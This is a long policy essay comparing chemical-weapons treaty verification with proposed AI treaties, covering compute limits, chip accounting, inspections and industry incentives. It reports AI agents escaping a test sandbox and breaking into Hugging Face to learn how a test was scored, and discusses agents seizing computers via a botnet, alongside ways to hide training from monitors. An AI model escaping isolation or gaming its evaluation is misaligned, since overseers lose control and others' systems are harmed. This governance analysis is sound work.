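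Factory inspections were not to blame for missing this, because inspectors who visit declared civilian plants had no routine access to secret military sites. The OPCW's experts had doubted Syria's declaration for years but lacked the means to make Assad's government answer their questions. The sites became accessible when that government fell.

The chlorine attacks in Syria showed a different limit of the reporting rules. They were illegal, but nobody could have used the rules to anticipate them. Syria also had lawful uses for chlorine, and a declaration system that tracked every cylinder would have had to cover waterworks and swimming pools.

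Trade is the one area where the industry rules might have done more. A weapons programme needs precursors and equipment, and some of these come from foreign companies. In November 2023, ten years after the Ghouta attack, the Conference of the States Parties urged governments to prevent transfers to Syria of toxic chemicals, precursors and dual-use manufacturing equipment, as a delegate noted in the United Nations' *Security Council, in Briefing, Told ‘Gaps, Inconsistencies and Discrepancies’ Persist*. Earlier controls might still have had little effect, because Syria had been trying to make its own precursors. Tucker cites a report that Iran helped Syria plan, build and manage five pilot plants.

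The members eventually suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, the first time they had done this to any country, and restored them in July 2026 in return for the new government's cooperation, according to Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026).

### Two poisons and tear gas

The British government holds Russian operatives responsible for the Novichok attack in Salisbury in 2018, which led to the death of Dawn Sturgess, a local woman. The Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned with a Novichok in 2020. In February 2026 Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden said that another poison, epibatidine, had killed him in prison in 2024. Russia denies responsibility for these attacks.

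Epibatidine first came from a South American frog. Chemists have made it in laboratories since the 1990s while looking for new painkillers, but they gave up on it as a medicine because it was too hard to keep the dose safe. It is not on any of the three lists, but Arias told the five governments that the Convention would still ban using it to kill, whatever its source.

Industry inspections could hardly have prevented these poisonings. The thresholds for ordinary plants start at kilograms and mostly run to tonnes, while a tiny amount can kill one person. The Novichoks were unlisted in 2018, but listing them would have helped only if the laboratory's government had honestly declared the work done there. The rules for Schedule 1 laboratories are more relevant than the rules for factories, but they also depend on governments reporting their own work.

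OPCW experts made three visits to Ukraine to help its government and confirmed that samples from the battlefield contained CS, a common tear gas. Each side has accused the other of using chemical weapons. In November 2026 Ukraine published a national report that blamed Russian forces for using riot control agents. Britain endorsed the report's conclusions in a statement published by the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero, and added that the Technical Secretariat had confirmed that the report's methods met the Secretariat's standards.

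That is not an OPCW finding against Russia. The Secretariat has a standing mandate to identify perpetrators only in Syria, and OPCW members would have to extend that mandate to Ukraine. A factory inspection would not have helped here either, because making CS for police forces is legal and the violation is using it on a battlefield.

*The Case Against the Chemical Weapons Convention* (National Center for Public Policy Research, 1997) predicted that governments would ignore evidence of cheating rather than put a treaty at risk. No challenge inspection has ever taken place, which supports that prediction. Syria's suspension counts against it, though the suspension came eight years after Syria joined. On the public evidence, the failures in these cases were mostly in the procedures for confronting a government. Investigators have not traced any of the known attacks to a weapons line in a declared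 civilian plant.

### Smaller plants in more countries

The negotiators designed the inspections around the chemical industry of the 1980s. Since then, multipurpose plants, where workers can quickly rearrange the reactors and pipes, have spread to countries with lower labour costs, and Tucker singled out China and India. He cited an estimate that 10 to 15 per cent of the plants making unlisted organic chemicals had equipment flexible enough to switch fairly easily to making a warfare agent.

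About 4,500 such plants were on the register at the time, so that would be 450 to 675 plants. If the OPCW could identify them and devote to them all 130 of the visits it made to this category in 2025, inspectors would see each one every three and a half to five years. So the shortage of inspectors may be less serious than it looks, and the lack of information about which plants are flexible may be more serious. Tucker wanted States Parties to supply that information voluntarily.

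Some plants are also shrinking. In a microreactor, chemicals flow continuously through a vessel the size of a credit card, and a company can raise output by running many vessels side by side. Firms like microreactors because they are safer and waste less energy. They are awkward for inspectors because such a plant might fit in a bedroom and give off little of the heat and waste that analysts look for from outside. The checklist that British firms receive includes questions about reactor size, which suit an older kind of factory.

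The move to new countries strains trade controls as well. In 2010, forty-one countries coordinated their export rules for dual-use chemicals and equipment through an informal body called the Australia Group. China and Russia were not members. If a German company turned a buyer down, the buyer could try a supplier elsewhere, and governments with new chemical industries did not always enforce the rules they had.

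Manufacturers now use modified yeast or bacteria to make some complex chemicals, and use chemistry to make some substances that once came only from living things. Tucker noted that routine verification did not cover the production of peptides, which are short fragments of protein, and that it was unclear which production methods the treaty's phrase "by synthesis" covered. The ban applies to a poison however someone makes it, but firms need to know whether they must declare production by fermentation.

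### AI and chemicals on no list

In 2025 a group of 15 experts spent a year studying how AI might affect the Convention. They concluded in OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that AI tools that help chemists predict a molecule's properties and plan how to make it could also reduce the time and expertise needed to design or modify toxic chemicals.

The purpose-based ban already covers any weapon made from such a design. The lists are more vulnerable, because software can propose new molecules far faster than diplomats can list them. If more of the danger comes from unlisted chemicals, searches for listed ones will reveal less.

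However, designing a molecule is only part of making a weapon. Writing about an earlier technique for screening large numbers of compounds, Tucker noted that a highly toxic substance still has to survive storage, spread effectively and be affordable to produce. Many would-be poisoners have failed because of these obstacles, and a design tool removes only some of them.

For that reason the experts' concern about automated laboratories may matter more in the long run. These laboratories run experiments with little human help, and some take instructions from remote customers. They are still mostly confined to advanced research. As they spread, a weapons programme might need fewer skilled chemists, and the person giving instructions might be in a different country from the equipment. The OPCW group warned that this could change the traditional signs of weapons work. Unlike a pesticide plant,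 a laboratory run by software may have hardly any staff for inspectors to question.

The same technology could help inspectors. The group proposed using AI to extract data from old and new declarations and flag inconsistencies, with people making the final judgement. This might save time on import and export figures, which often don't match. Toxicity predictions could also help the OPCW anticipate dangerous chemicals before anyone uses them. But the software would still depend on governments' declarations, which for most unlisted plants give an address and a range of tonnages.

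## What an AI treaty could ban, list, declare and inspect

An inspector at a pesticide plant can look for sarin, because sarin and the pesticide are different substances. An inspector would have nothing comparable to look for in an AI model, because the same model can help a student with chemistry homework, a company with a new drug and a criminal with a poison. This overlap between legitimate and harmful uses affects every part of the Convention that an AI treaty might copy, some much more than others.

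### Why some dual-use weapons are easier to control

Almost every weapon is related to some civilian technology, so that overlap alone cannot explain why governments have agreed to control some weapons and not others. *Dual Use Deception*, a 2023 paper by the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe, argues that two features of a technology matter. One is how easily an outsider can tell its military uses from its civilian ones. A battleship is easy to tell from a cargo ship because it has heavy guns and armour, but a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. The other is integration, meaning how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology.

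Governments need closer inspections to catch cheating when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike. Inspections also reveal more about unrelated weapons and products when the technology is widely used. A treaty is hardest to design when both are true, because governments then reject the inspections that would make it credible. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone". They examined 24 military technologies, some of them in more than one period, and the table gives examples.

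| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles since 1970: agreements with varied checks | Warships: agreements without inspections |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear technology: an agreement with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, and drones since 2006: no agreement |

Anti-satellite weapons show how both problems can prevent a treaty. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. The United States and the Soviet Union tried to agree on limits three times between 1978 and 1989. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban, and that cooperative checks could expose sensitive information about American satellites.

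Military and civilian uses of chemicals are also hard to tell apart, and chemicals are used throughout civilian industry. But chemical weapons had only a narrow role in most armed forces, so a routine visit to a dye factory revealed little about a country's other weapons. The risk of disclosure in routine inspections was therefore mainly to companies, and the negotiators could reduce it with rules on trade secrets.

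AI appears to do badly on both scales. Vaynman and Volpe did not include it among the 24 technologies they scored, but they conclude that attempts to control it will face "insurmountable challenges". Any sign that a system was military would probably be hidden in its code, which governments would hesitate to show inspectors because similar AI might run many of their other weapons and their companies' products.

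This prediction is worth taking seriously, but the two scales are not enough to establish it. Vaynman and Volpe give biotechnology since 1953 the same scores as chemicals, rating both as having few military uses and many civilian ones, with the two kinds of use hard to tell apart. Yet the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspections, while the Chemical Weapons Convention opens thousands of sites to them. Something besides these scores must explain the difference, and Vaynman and Volpe themselves say that technology does not determine the outcome.

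A technology can also become easier to control. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on long-range missiles. Space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites as missiles, so the Americans wanted extensive inspections. The Soviets refused and the talks failed. By the early 1970s the missiles, unlike the space rockets, stood in underground silos, so the United States stopped asking for inspections.

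Most proposals for an AI treaty seek a similar change by controlling large collections of specialised chips, which are much easier to see than software. Vaynman and Volpe left components such as microprocessors out of their data, so the data cannot show whether this would work.

### A ban on harmful purposes

Under the general purpose criterion, a toxic chemical is a weapon unless its holder has a permitted purpose for it. An AI treaty could work in much the same way. It might, for example, forbid governments to develop or use any AI system to design biological weapons or shut down another country's power grid. Ordinary products would stay legal, and the ban would cover future systems however they worked.

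Vaynman and Volpe suggest something close to this for technologies in the dead zone. They think governments may do better to control behaviour than to limit what countries possess, because an outsider can often see the effects of an attack without inspecting the system behind it. They admit that other governments can then respond only after the damage is done.

Enforcing the rule earlier would require evidence of purpose. A chemical's quantity and packaging provide some, but AI has no good equivalent of tonnage, because a hospital and a weapons laboratory could run the same number of copies of the same model.

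Investigators could look instead at what a government did with the model, such as removing its safeguards, training it further on data about toxins or giving access only to a military unit. But these changes might leave little evidence. Fine-tuning, which is further training that adapts a finished model, typically takes less than 1 per cent of the computing power of the original training, according to a study cited in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). A government could therefore convert a civilian model far more quickly than it could convert a pesticide plant.

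A purpose rule also fails to cover unintended harm. Suppose a company tests how well its AI agents, models that perform tasks with software tools, can carry out cyberattacks. The company means to keep the agents isolated, but they get out and break into another company's systems to find out how the test is scored.

The developer's purpose is to test its own models, which almost any treaty would permit, just as the Convention permits research on protection against chemical weapons. It would be strange to say the developer used a weapon against the other company. The agents are pursuing a goal, but the Convention's definition depends on what people and governments intend, and a court may not be able to treat a program's goal as intent.

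The Convention does not cover accidents either. Governments deal with disasters such as the Bhopal gas leak through industrial safety law. This division works reasonably well for chemicals because a leak does not target anyone, but an AI accident can look very much like an attack.

A treaty meant to prevent such cases would need rules that apply whatever the developer's purpose. It could require developers to isolate dangerous tests, keep records of what agents do and report escapes quickly. The Convention's rules for Schedule 1 chemicals are a partial model, since their 100-litre limit on a reaction vessel applies even to honest laboratories.

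Rules that depend on visible effects would also be hard to apply after such an escape, because the victim might see the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible. The developer might not realise at first that the agents were its own. A foreign government could take even longer to find out, and might meanwhile blame the wrong country.

### Finding something to list

The Convention's strictest list, Schedule 1, works because almost nobody has a peaceful reason to own the chemicals on it, such as sarin. An AI model's dangerous and useful abilities are stored together in its weights, the numbers inside the model, so a treaty could not list the dangerous abilities without the useful ones. Its drafters would need to list something else that correlates with danger.

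| What to list | What inspectors could check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | How many there are, where and who owns them | The same chips do harmless work |
| Training compute | The number of operations used to train a model | Better methods need fewer operations |
| Tested capabilities | Results on agreed tests | Tests can miss unexpected dangers |

Chips are the closest equivalent to precursors, since developers need thousands of them to train a leading model. They are expensive, and as of 2023 only three companies in the world made the most advanced kinds: TSMC, Samsung and Intel. Inspectors of chemical plants have always had to deal with far more suppliers. But a register of chips, like a declaration of phosgene, shows mainly that somebody has the means to do harm, not what they are doing with it.

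Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is a better guide to what the chips have produced. Specialists count it in floating-point operations (FLOP). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that believes AI much smarter than humans could cause human extinction, has drafted a treaty that would limit it. The draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither.

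The two levels resemble the Convention's separate thresholds for declaration and inspection, but the upper one bans a training run because of its size, even if the developer wants to find a cancer drug. Several existing models are above it. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. People could keep using existing AI, but developers could not train new models on that scale. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP, and developers who cross it face extra duties, such as assessing risks, rather than a ban.

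A model's tested capabilities are the most direct measure of its danger. A treaty could require developers to test, for example, how much a model helps a novice to make a nerve agent. The same rules would then apply to a small model as to a large one that gave the same help.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless rejects tests as the main trigger for restrictions. Testers can look only for dangers they have thought of. The Novichok agents posed a similar problem before they were on the Convention's lists. Testers also need a model to test, whereas a limit on compute can stop a developer before the model exists.

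Fujimoto and Benz (2026), two researchers at a US national laboratory, have a more basic doubt about whether AI models can be inspected. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, they point out that arms control has relied on physical measurements that trained people can check against an objective standard. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, inspectors measured neutrons from warheads to distinguish a banned Soviet missile, the SS-20, from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. No instrument can determine from a model's weights whether it will cause harm, and research on what happens inside models has not produced evidence that all experts would accept.

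This objection is strong against a list of capabilities but weaker against a list of chips, which inspectors can count, or a limit on compute, which they can at least estimate. However, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) stresses that even if inspectors can prove that a developer used fewer than a certain number of operations, somebody still has to show that this limit keeps people safe.

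Using both compute and tests seems more sensible than relying on any one list. Compute could determine which models need scrutiny, and tests could then help determine what their developers may do with them. The Convention similarly uses tonnage to decide which plants inspectors may visit, not to judge whether those plants have done anything wrong.

### A limit that loosens every year

A tonne of sarin is as deadly today as it was in 1997. A fixed amount of training compute produces a better model each year, because researchers find ways to get more from the same number of operations. If their methods become *g* times as efficient each year, then after *t* years a fixed limit allows a model as capable as one that would originally have needed:

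original limit × *g*^*t*

If training efficiency triples every year, a ban at 10^24 FLOP would after three years allow models that would have needed 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP when governments signed the treaty, which is 27 times the limit. If efficiency instead grows sixfold every year, the ban would by then allow models that would have needed about 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP, or 216 times the limit.

Nobody knows the rate precisely. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold improvement each year. The 95 per cent confidence interval was five to 14 months, or about 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. At those rates, the limit would become between 6 and 147 times looser over three years.

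The true figure could lie outside that range. Ho and colleagues studied models up to 2023 and measured how well they predicted text, not how dangerous they were. Developers can also reduce training compute by training a small model on the answers of a large one (distillation), or by letting a finished model use more computing power on each question. Ansari cites work showing that a company could train a large "teacher" model, never release it, and sell a distilled model that stays below the threshold. But some improvements may help only with very large training runs, and a treaty that limited those runs would presumably slow the research as well.

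The treaty's managers could lower the limit to keep up. To keep the MIRI ban at its original strength for three years, they would have to cut the limit from 10^24 FLOP to about 3.7 × 10^22 at the slower rate of three times a year, or to about 4.6 × 10^21 at six times a year. The lower limit is within the range where the draft now lets anyone train a model without permission, so the ban would reach universities and small companies it was not meant to regulate.

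Scher and colleagues expect this problem, which is one reason their draft also restricts some research on AI methods. The Convention has no close equivalent. It forbids governments to develop chemical weapons, but a chemist may look for a more efficient way to make a pesticide. A ban on research into better training methods would be much harder to enforce than a limit on chips, because people can develop ideas without a data centre. The draft relies partly on interviews and whistleblowers to enforce its research restrictions.

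Slow revision would weaken a compute limit. The Novichok agents joined Schedule 1 more than two years after the Salisbury attack. In two years, a compute limit would become 9 times looser at the lower rate and 36 times looser at the higher one. The European Union's procedure is quicker because the European Commission can change the AI Act's threshold without full approval from Parliament.

Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest giving this job to an expert panel, which would calibrate the limit against a broad set of tests. If a new model matched an older one on those tests with a tenth of the compute, the panel would know roughly how far to lower the limit. Using tests this way is better than relying on them to detect every danger, because the panel only has to compare models. But Al Ramiah and colleagues admit that nobody has worked out which tests to use, and that the panel would need a large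 safety margin.

### Declaring and counting chips

Declarations carry over to AI better than lists do. Data centres are large, contain expensive equipment and use a great deal of electricity, and their owners already keep records of who uses the chips. Baker and colleagues give inspectors similar tasks to those of chemical inspectors. They would check that declared work was what the owner claimed and that no declared site had unexplained capacity, and they would also look for undeclared sites.

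Some of this needs no new technology. MIRI's earlier report, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), describes inspectors who visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. It favours tracking chips over searching for secret data centres, because only a few companies make advanced chips and inspectors could follow the chips from the factory. A secret data centre might be hard to find, and several small sites could work together as one.

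The inspectors could then do something like a mass balance, counting hours of chip use instead of tonnes of thiodiglycol. For example, a data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If its records accounted for 6.9 million, the other 300,000, about 4 per cent, might be idle time, repairs or a secret training run.

If each chip can do 10^15 operations a second and runs at half that speed, those missing hours could provide about 5.4 × 10^23 FLOP. That is 54 times the MIRI draft's monitoring threshold and more than half the threshold above which it bans training. Two such months would provide enough computation for a banned training run, so a small error in the accounts can hide a serious violation, as it can at a large chemical plant.

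The inspectors would also need to know that the recorded work was genuine. They could rerun small parts of it on computers that both sides trusted and compare the results. Software can also recognise AI training from signs such as power use and network traffic, though it cannot distinguish training from a climate simulation by power use alone. Ansari reports that one method of recognising training was right 95 per cent of the time across ten types of model, but only where the data centre cooperated. Nobody has systematically tested the method against an owner who disguises the work.

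Baker and colleagues, who are among the more optimistic researchers, describe six largely independent ways to check compliance: security features inside the chips, devices that record data passing between chips, sensors that measure power use and other activity, protection for whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They found a plausible answer to every practical problem they identified. A government that cheated would have to defeat several of these methods at once, whereas a chemical firm that kept false records might deceive an inspector who took no samples.

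Their optimism depends on further research. Much of the equipment does not exist yet or has never been tested against a determined attacker, and they expect that cheats could get round the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. The methods that rely on people could start sooner, but how well they worked would depend on how many employees knew about a violation and how loyal they were. Scher and Thiergart likewise say that the vast majority of the methods in their report need years of research.

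A cheat could also divide the work among smaller runs or distant sites. Ansari cites a calculation that the developers of BLOOM, a language model that took 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP to train, could in theory have hidden the training as 58 runs of 10^22 FLOP each. Start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across several continents, and one such project exchanged data only once every 38 minutes. It is unclear whether these methods can keep up with the most advanced models. If they can, inspectors who look for one huge building may miss the training.

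The MIRI draft addresses this by limiting the chips anyone may keep outside a monitored site to the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. On the same assumptions about speed, 16 H100s would take about two weeks to reach 10^22 FLOP and about four years to reach 10^24. Someone using only these chips could therefore exceed the monitoring threshold fairly easily, but could not practically break the ban.

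Fifty groups working together without any loss of speed could reach 10^24 in about a month. Their 800 chips would cost about $25 million, a trivial sum for a government. The limit would work only if the chip register were good enough to show that somebody had bought 800 chips.

### Copies that leave no gap

The mass balance stops working once a model exists. An inspector can detect the theft of thiodiglycol by measuring how much is missing from the tank, but copying a model leaves the original file in place. Even counting every chip in a country would not tell an inspector how many copies of a model the country has.

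Running a model also takes far fewer chips than training one, so somebody could run a leaked model on equipment too small to declare. Developers have already published the weights of many models, and nobody can withdraw those copies. Inspectors would therefore have to stop a forbidden model during training or prevent it from leaking. The OPCW has more time, because a factory secretly making a chemical agent needs materials and workers for every new tonne.

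Scher and Thiergart propose keeping the weights inside a secure, closely monitored data centre. They also suggest slowing the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips, for example, could have fast links inside it and a slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry text to and from users, but not the much larger amounts of data that groups exchange when they train a model together. It would also slow a thief trying to copy the weights.

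This is one of the more promising ideas in the literature because it makes permitted uses visibly different from forbidden ones, as the missile silos did. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could implement it with small changes to existing equipment. It would not reveal whether users were asking about homework or nerve agents, so it could support a limit on training but not a ban on harmful purposes.

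### A secret that fits in one file

The Convention's rules on secrecy assume that an inspector can learn only part of what a company knows. A competitor with the secrets that the Monsanto engineer collected in the 1990 trial inspection would still have had to build a plant and learn to run it. Someone who stole the weights of a leading AI model would have the finished product and, with enough chips, could use it at once.

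Model weights are in one respect easier to protect from inspectors than a chemical process. An inspector can remember the name of a catalyst but can't memorise a file that may run to terabytes, and the data centre's operator has a fair chance of noticing if someone copies out a file that large. Training methods are harder to protect, because an inspector who reads the code could leave with a valuable idea. If the idea spread, developers could also do slightly more within any fixed compute limit.

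Chemical firms can have samples analysed on site for listed chemicals and nothing else. AI developers might get similar protection from a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved. Inspectors could test a model there without seeing its weights. They would also need proof that the tested model was the one the company used, and not a harmless substitute.

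This depends on trusting the chip. A chemical company can examine an inspector's instruments before allowing them on site, but a hidden flaw in a chip with billions of transistors is much harder to find. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against a well-funded, skilled government. They call computers that rival governments would both trust "a tall order".

Ansari argues for a lower standard. The seals that nuclear inspectors put on equipment can be broken by a determined government, but not without leaving a trace. Tampering with chips could leave a trace too. A government might be able to open and alter a few chips in a laboratory, but altering thousands would be impractical. The standard seems reasonable for chips already in use, but it offers little protection against a flaw planted at the factory, because every chip would have the flaw and none would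 show damage.

Governments would still have to decide how much openness they could accept. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares five security arrangements, including the OPCW and the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected a proposal for verifying compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, partly because it worried about companies' secrets. That treaty had no inspections that could have detected the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme. Wasil and colleagues expect governments to accept openness about AI in proportion to the danger they see. If so, the technical methods of verification may matter less than whether something frightens governments first.

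### An inspectorate for AI

In June 2026 Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, researchers connected with Uppsala University in Sweden, published *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, the plan that borrows most openly from the OPCW. They looked at 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties. In two-country treaties, the countries nearly always inspected each other. Treaties with many members used an institution's inspectors 47.4 per cent of the time, about ten times as often as two-country treaties did. The researchers concluded that a worldwide AI treaty would need its own organisation, and recommended the OPCW as the model, especially for its work with industry.

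The OPCW relies on declarations and occasional visits, but the proposed AI organisation would continuously monitor power grids, chip exports and the use of cloud computing. Inspectors would visit the most important data centres routinely, and others when the monitoring found something unusual or a government requested a visit.

Their most interesting change concerns challenge inspections, which no government has ever requested under the Convention. An unexplained surge in computing could trigger an AI inspection automatically, which would remove a real obstacle because no government would have to accuse another. But false alarms could quickly discredit the system, and Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring misidentifies other work as AI training. The suspected country would also still have to let the inspectors in.

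Andersson Sundén and colleagues name three ways in which the comparison with arms control fails. AI's civilian and dangerous uses overlap more than those of sarin. An inspector at the OPCW or its nuclear counterpart earns $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a leading AI company may earn $500,000 to $3 million. AI also changes substantially every six to 24 months, whereas they think the inspection rules of 1997 still largely fit chemical weapons. The Novichoks and the spread of small, flexible plants suggest that those rules fit less well than the researchers think, but AI does change faster. The researchers also leave open whether the United States and China would ever agree to such a treaty.

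The MIRI draft would give much more power to those two countries. They would be the first members of its Executive Council, which could later admit others, while the OPCW's council has 41 members. The draft borrows challenge inspections from existing treaties to help find hidden chips. It also expects members to disrupt dangerous AI projects in countries that refuse to cooperate, which goes well beyond the OPCW's powers.

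Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would mean giving up useful AI, ending the American lead, imposing losses on industry and risking leaks of sensitive information. They think it would work technically if governments adopted it now, but that advances in AI could weaken it, and they say the political will does not yet exist. They concede that nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous. They set the training limit low because they think setting it too high would be far worse than setting it too low. That argument will persuade mainly people who already share their view of the danger.

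Al Ramiah and colleagues cite the Convention as one of their models, but would rely more on prevention than on inspection. Their "Compute Pause Button" includes chips that stop after a set number of operations, registers of chip owners and identity checks on customers. Chemical weapons inspectors have no comparable way to shut down a chemical reactor remotely. Countries that import chips would probably object to equipment that a foreign power might be able to disable. The researchers also accept that the hardware is not ready.

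Today's largest AI training runs still need thousands of scarce chips, so controlling them would not require total control of the world's computers. Milton Mueller considers AI computing to be just distributed computing, and argues that controlling it would require such total control, which is unrealistic at best. Ansari describes this argument as the strongest sceptical position in the literature. Mueller's view could become true of the largest training runs later if developers learn to train leading models on ordinary equipment in many places.

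Ansari rated 20 ways of controlling AI through hardware and found that those a worldwide treaty needs most are generally the least developed. He cites an estimate that chips able to count their own operations would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to come into wide enough use. If work began in 2026, they would be ready between about 2032 and 2034. He thinks the few chip makers whose dominance makes such controls possible could lose that dominance by about 2032 on a pessimistic estimate, or 2036 on an optimistic one. The ratings and dates are partly his own judgement. He considers physical inspection one of the few treaty tools that are already usable, so governments could start counting chips by hand while engineers worked on the rest.

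## Whether AI firms have the same reasons to support a treaty

Inspectors would need data centre operators to let them in, even if they only counted chips. Chemical companies opened their plants to inspectors because they had little weapons business to lose, wanted to repair their reputations, and hoped to shape rules that were coming anyway. They also wanted competitors to face the same burdens, and American exporters feared losing sales if the United States stayed outside the Convention. AI companies in late 2026 have some of the same reasons, but how much they would lose from a treaty depends on what it banned.

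### From narrow bans to limits on development

A ban on using AI to design nerve agents would cost developers almost nothing, because they have no lawful customers for it. They already spend money trying to prevent such use. *The World Has Arms Control Regimes* (Sofi, 2026) describes a job at Anthropic for a specialist with at least five years' experience in chemical weapons or explosives defence, who would test what Anthropic's Claude models can do in these fields and help to stop misuse. OpenAI reportedly advertised a similar job. The OPCW cannot make either company hand over its test results. A treaty that required this might embarrass them but would hardly affect their sales.

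Bans on military uses would cost AI firms more, because governments pay for those uses. Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, the Pentagon then designated the company a "supply chain risk", and OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to take over its arrangement with the military. Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter urging their employers to resist military pressure.

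When chemical firms refused to sell the US government an ingredient for nerve gas weapons, the government gave up. An AI company that refuses a similar request may lose the contract to a rival. A binding ban would protect the company from that risk, but the rival and the Pentagon would both have reasons to oppose it.

Limits on development would affect AI companies' main product. They sell access to their most capable models and also use them to build better ones. Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq in November 2026, after warning investors that it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests, as Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026) reports. Many other people also have money at stake. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that roughly 40 per cent of the stock market was tied to expectations about AI. The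 chemical industry's highest estimate of what it could lose by staying outside the Convention was about 1 per cent of its exports.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, nevertheless wants a legal limit on development. AI models already help to build their successors, and he fears this process, known as recursive self-improvement, could advance faster than people's ability to control the results. He proposes that a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve future ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait.

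If a company finished a new leading model every 120 days, its newest model could help with this research 88 per cent of the time under a 14-day wait, but only 25 per cent of the time under a 90-day wait. The loss would be smaller in practice because the company could still use its previous model. But the rule Amodei wants for everybody would restrict a company much more than the one his company has adopted alone.

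Anthropic has also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January 2027. *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Freedom Bunker's hostile account of Amodei's proposals, reports that he called this "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead over the nearest rival, but no company would lose its place if all the leading companies waited that long.

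Axios describes AI companies as being in a prisoner's dilemma, in which all of them might be safer if they slowed down together, but each risks losing ground if it slows down alone. Chemical firms did not have this problem with weapons, because a company that refused to make nerve gas ingredients did not fall behind in paint or plastics. AI companies therefore need common rules more than chemical companies did, though they also have more to lose from such rules.

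### Reputation

Veterans made sick by Agent Orange sued the chemical industry. The best-known AI incident of 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the model-hosting company Hugging Face, did much less harm. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, acknowledged that it was easy to dismiss because nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. He worried that within six to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. This forecast is unlikely to shame AI firms as much as the sick veterans shamed chemical firms.

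The incident affected the people who run AI companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally", and the company paused some of its training. Voters also seem uneasy. Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy, told Newsweek that voters had used the November 2026 midterm elections to show they were "unhappy about AI" (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

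The public's concerns about AI range from lost jobs to human extinction, and a treaty would probably deal with only some of them. Chemical firms could improve their image by giving up a product that few of their customers bought, but AI companies can hardly give up AI. They would have to persuade the public that it had become safe enough.

Staff may put more pressure on AI companies than the public does. In the 1960s, students demonstrated against recruiters from Dow, which made napalm. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei says many people have joined Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, and he asks them to tell this to the companies they turned down. He claims that after a few such conversations, other companies become much more interested in the practice. He is describing his own company's success, but the story is plausible because skilled researchers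 are scarce.

However, competition for staff and customers does not necessarily make companies want a treaty. A company known for safety benefits from being safer than its rivals, and common rules could reduce that advantage. Common rules are more attractive when one company's accident damages every company's reputation. Amodei wants his competitors to see the Hugging Face incident this way, and to act as if it had happened to them.

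The incidents of 2026 may still have a comparable effect. The chemical industry decided to support a ban in 1978, more than a decade after the protests against Dow. A serious accident with identifiable victims might change AI companies' behaviour much faster.

### What the companies have supported

AI companies' public statements show that they strongly want their competitors to bear equal burdens. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise to pause development if it could not show that its safety measures were adequate. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In June the company suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI development. All the leading developers would have to take part and show credibly that they had complied, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon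 start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). According to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape the wording.

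AI companies' support for the letter resembles the American chemical industry's 1978 decision to support a ban, six years before the United States presented a draft treaty. But supporting the letter required very little of companies, because it was a request for the means to slow down and included no guidance on when anyone should use them.

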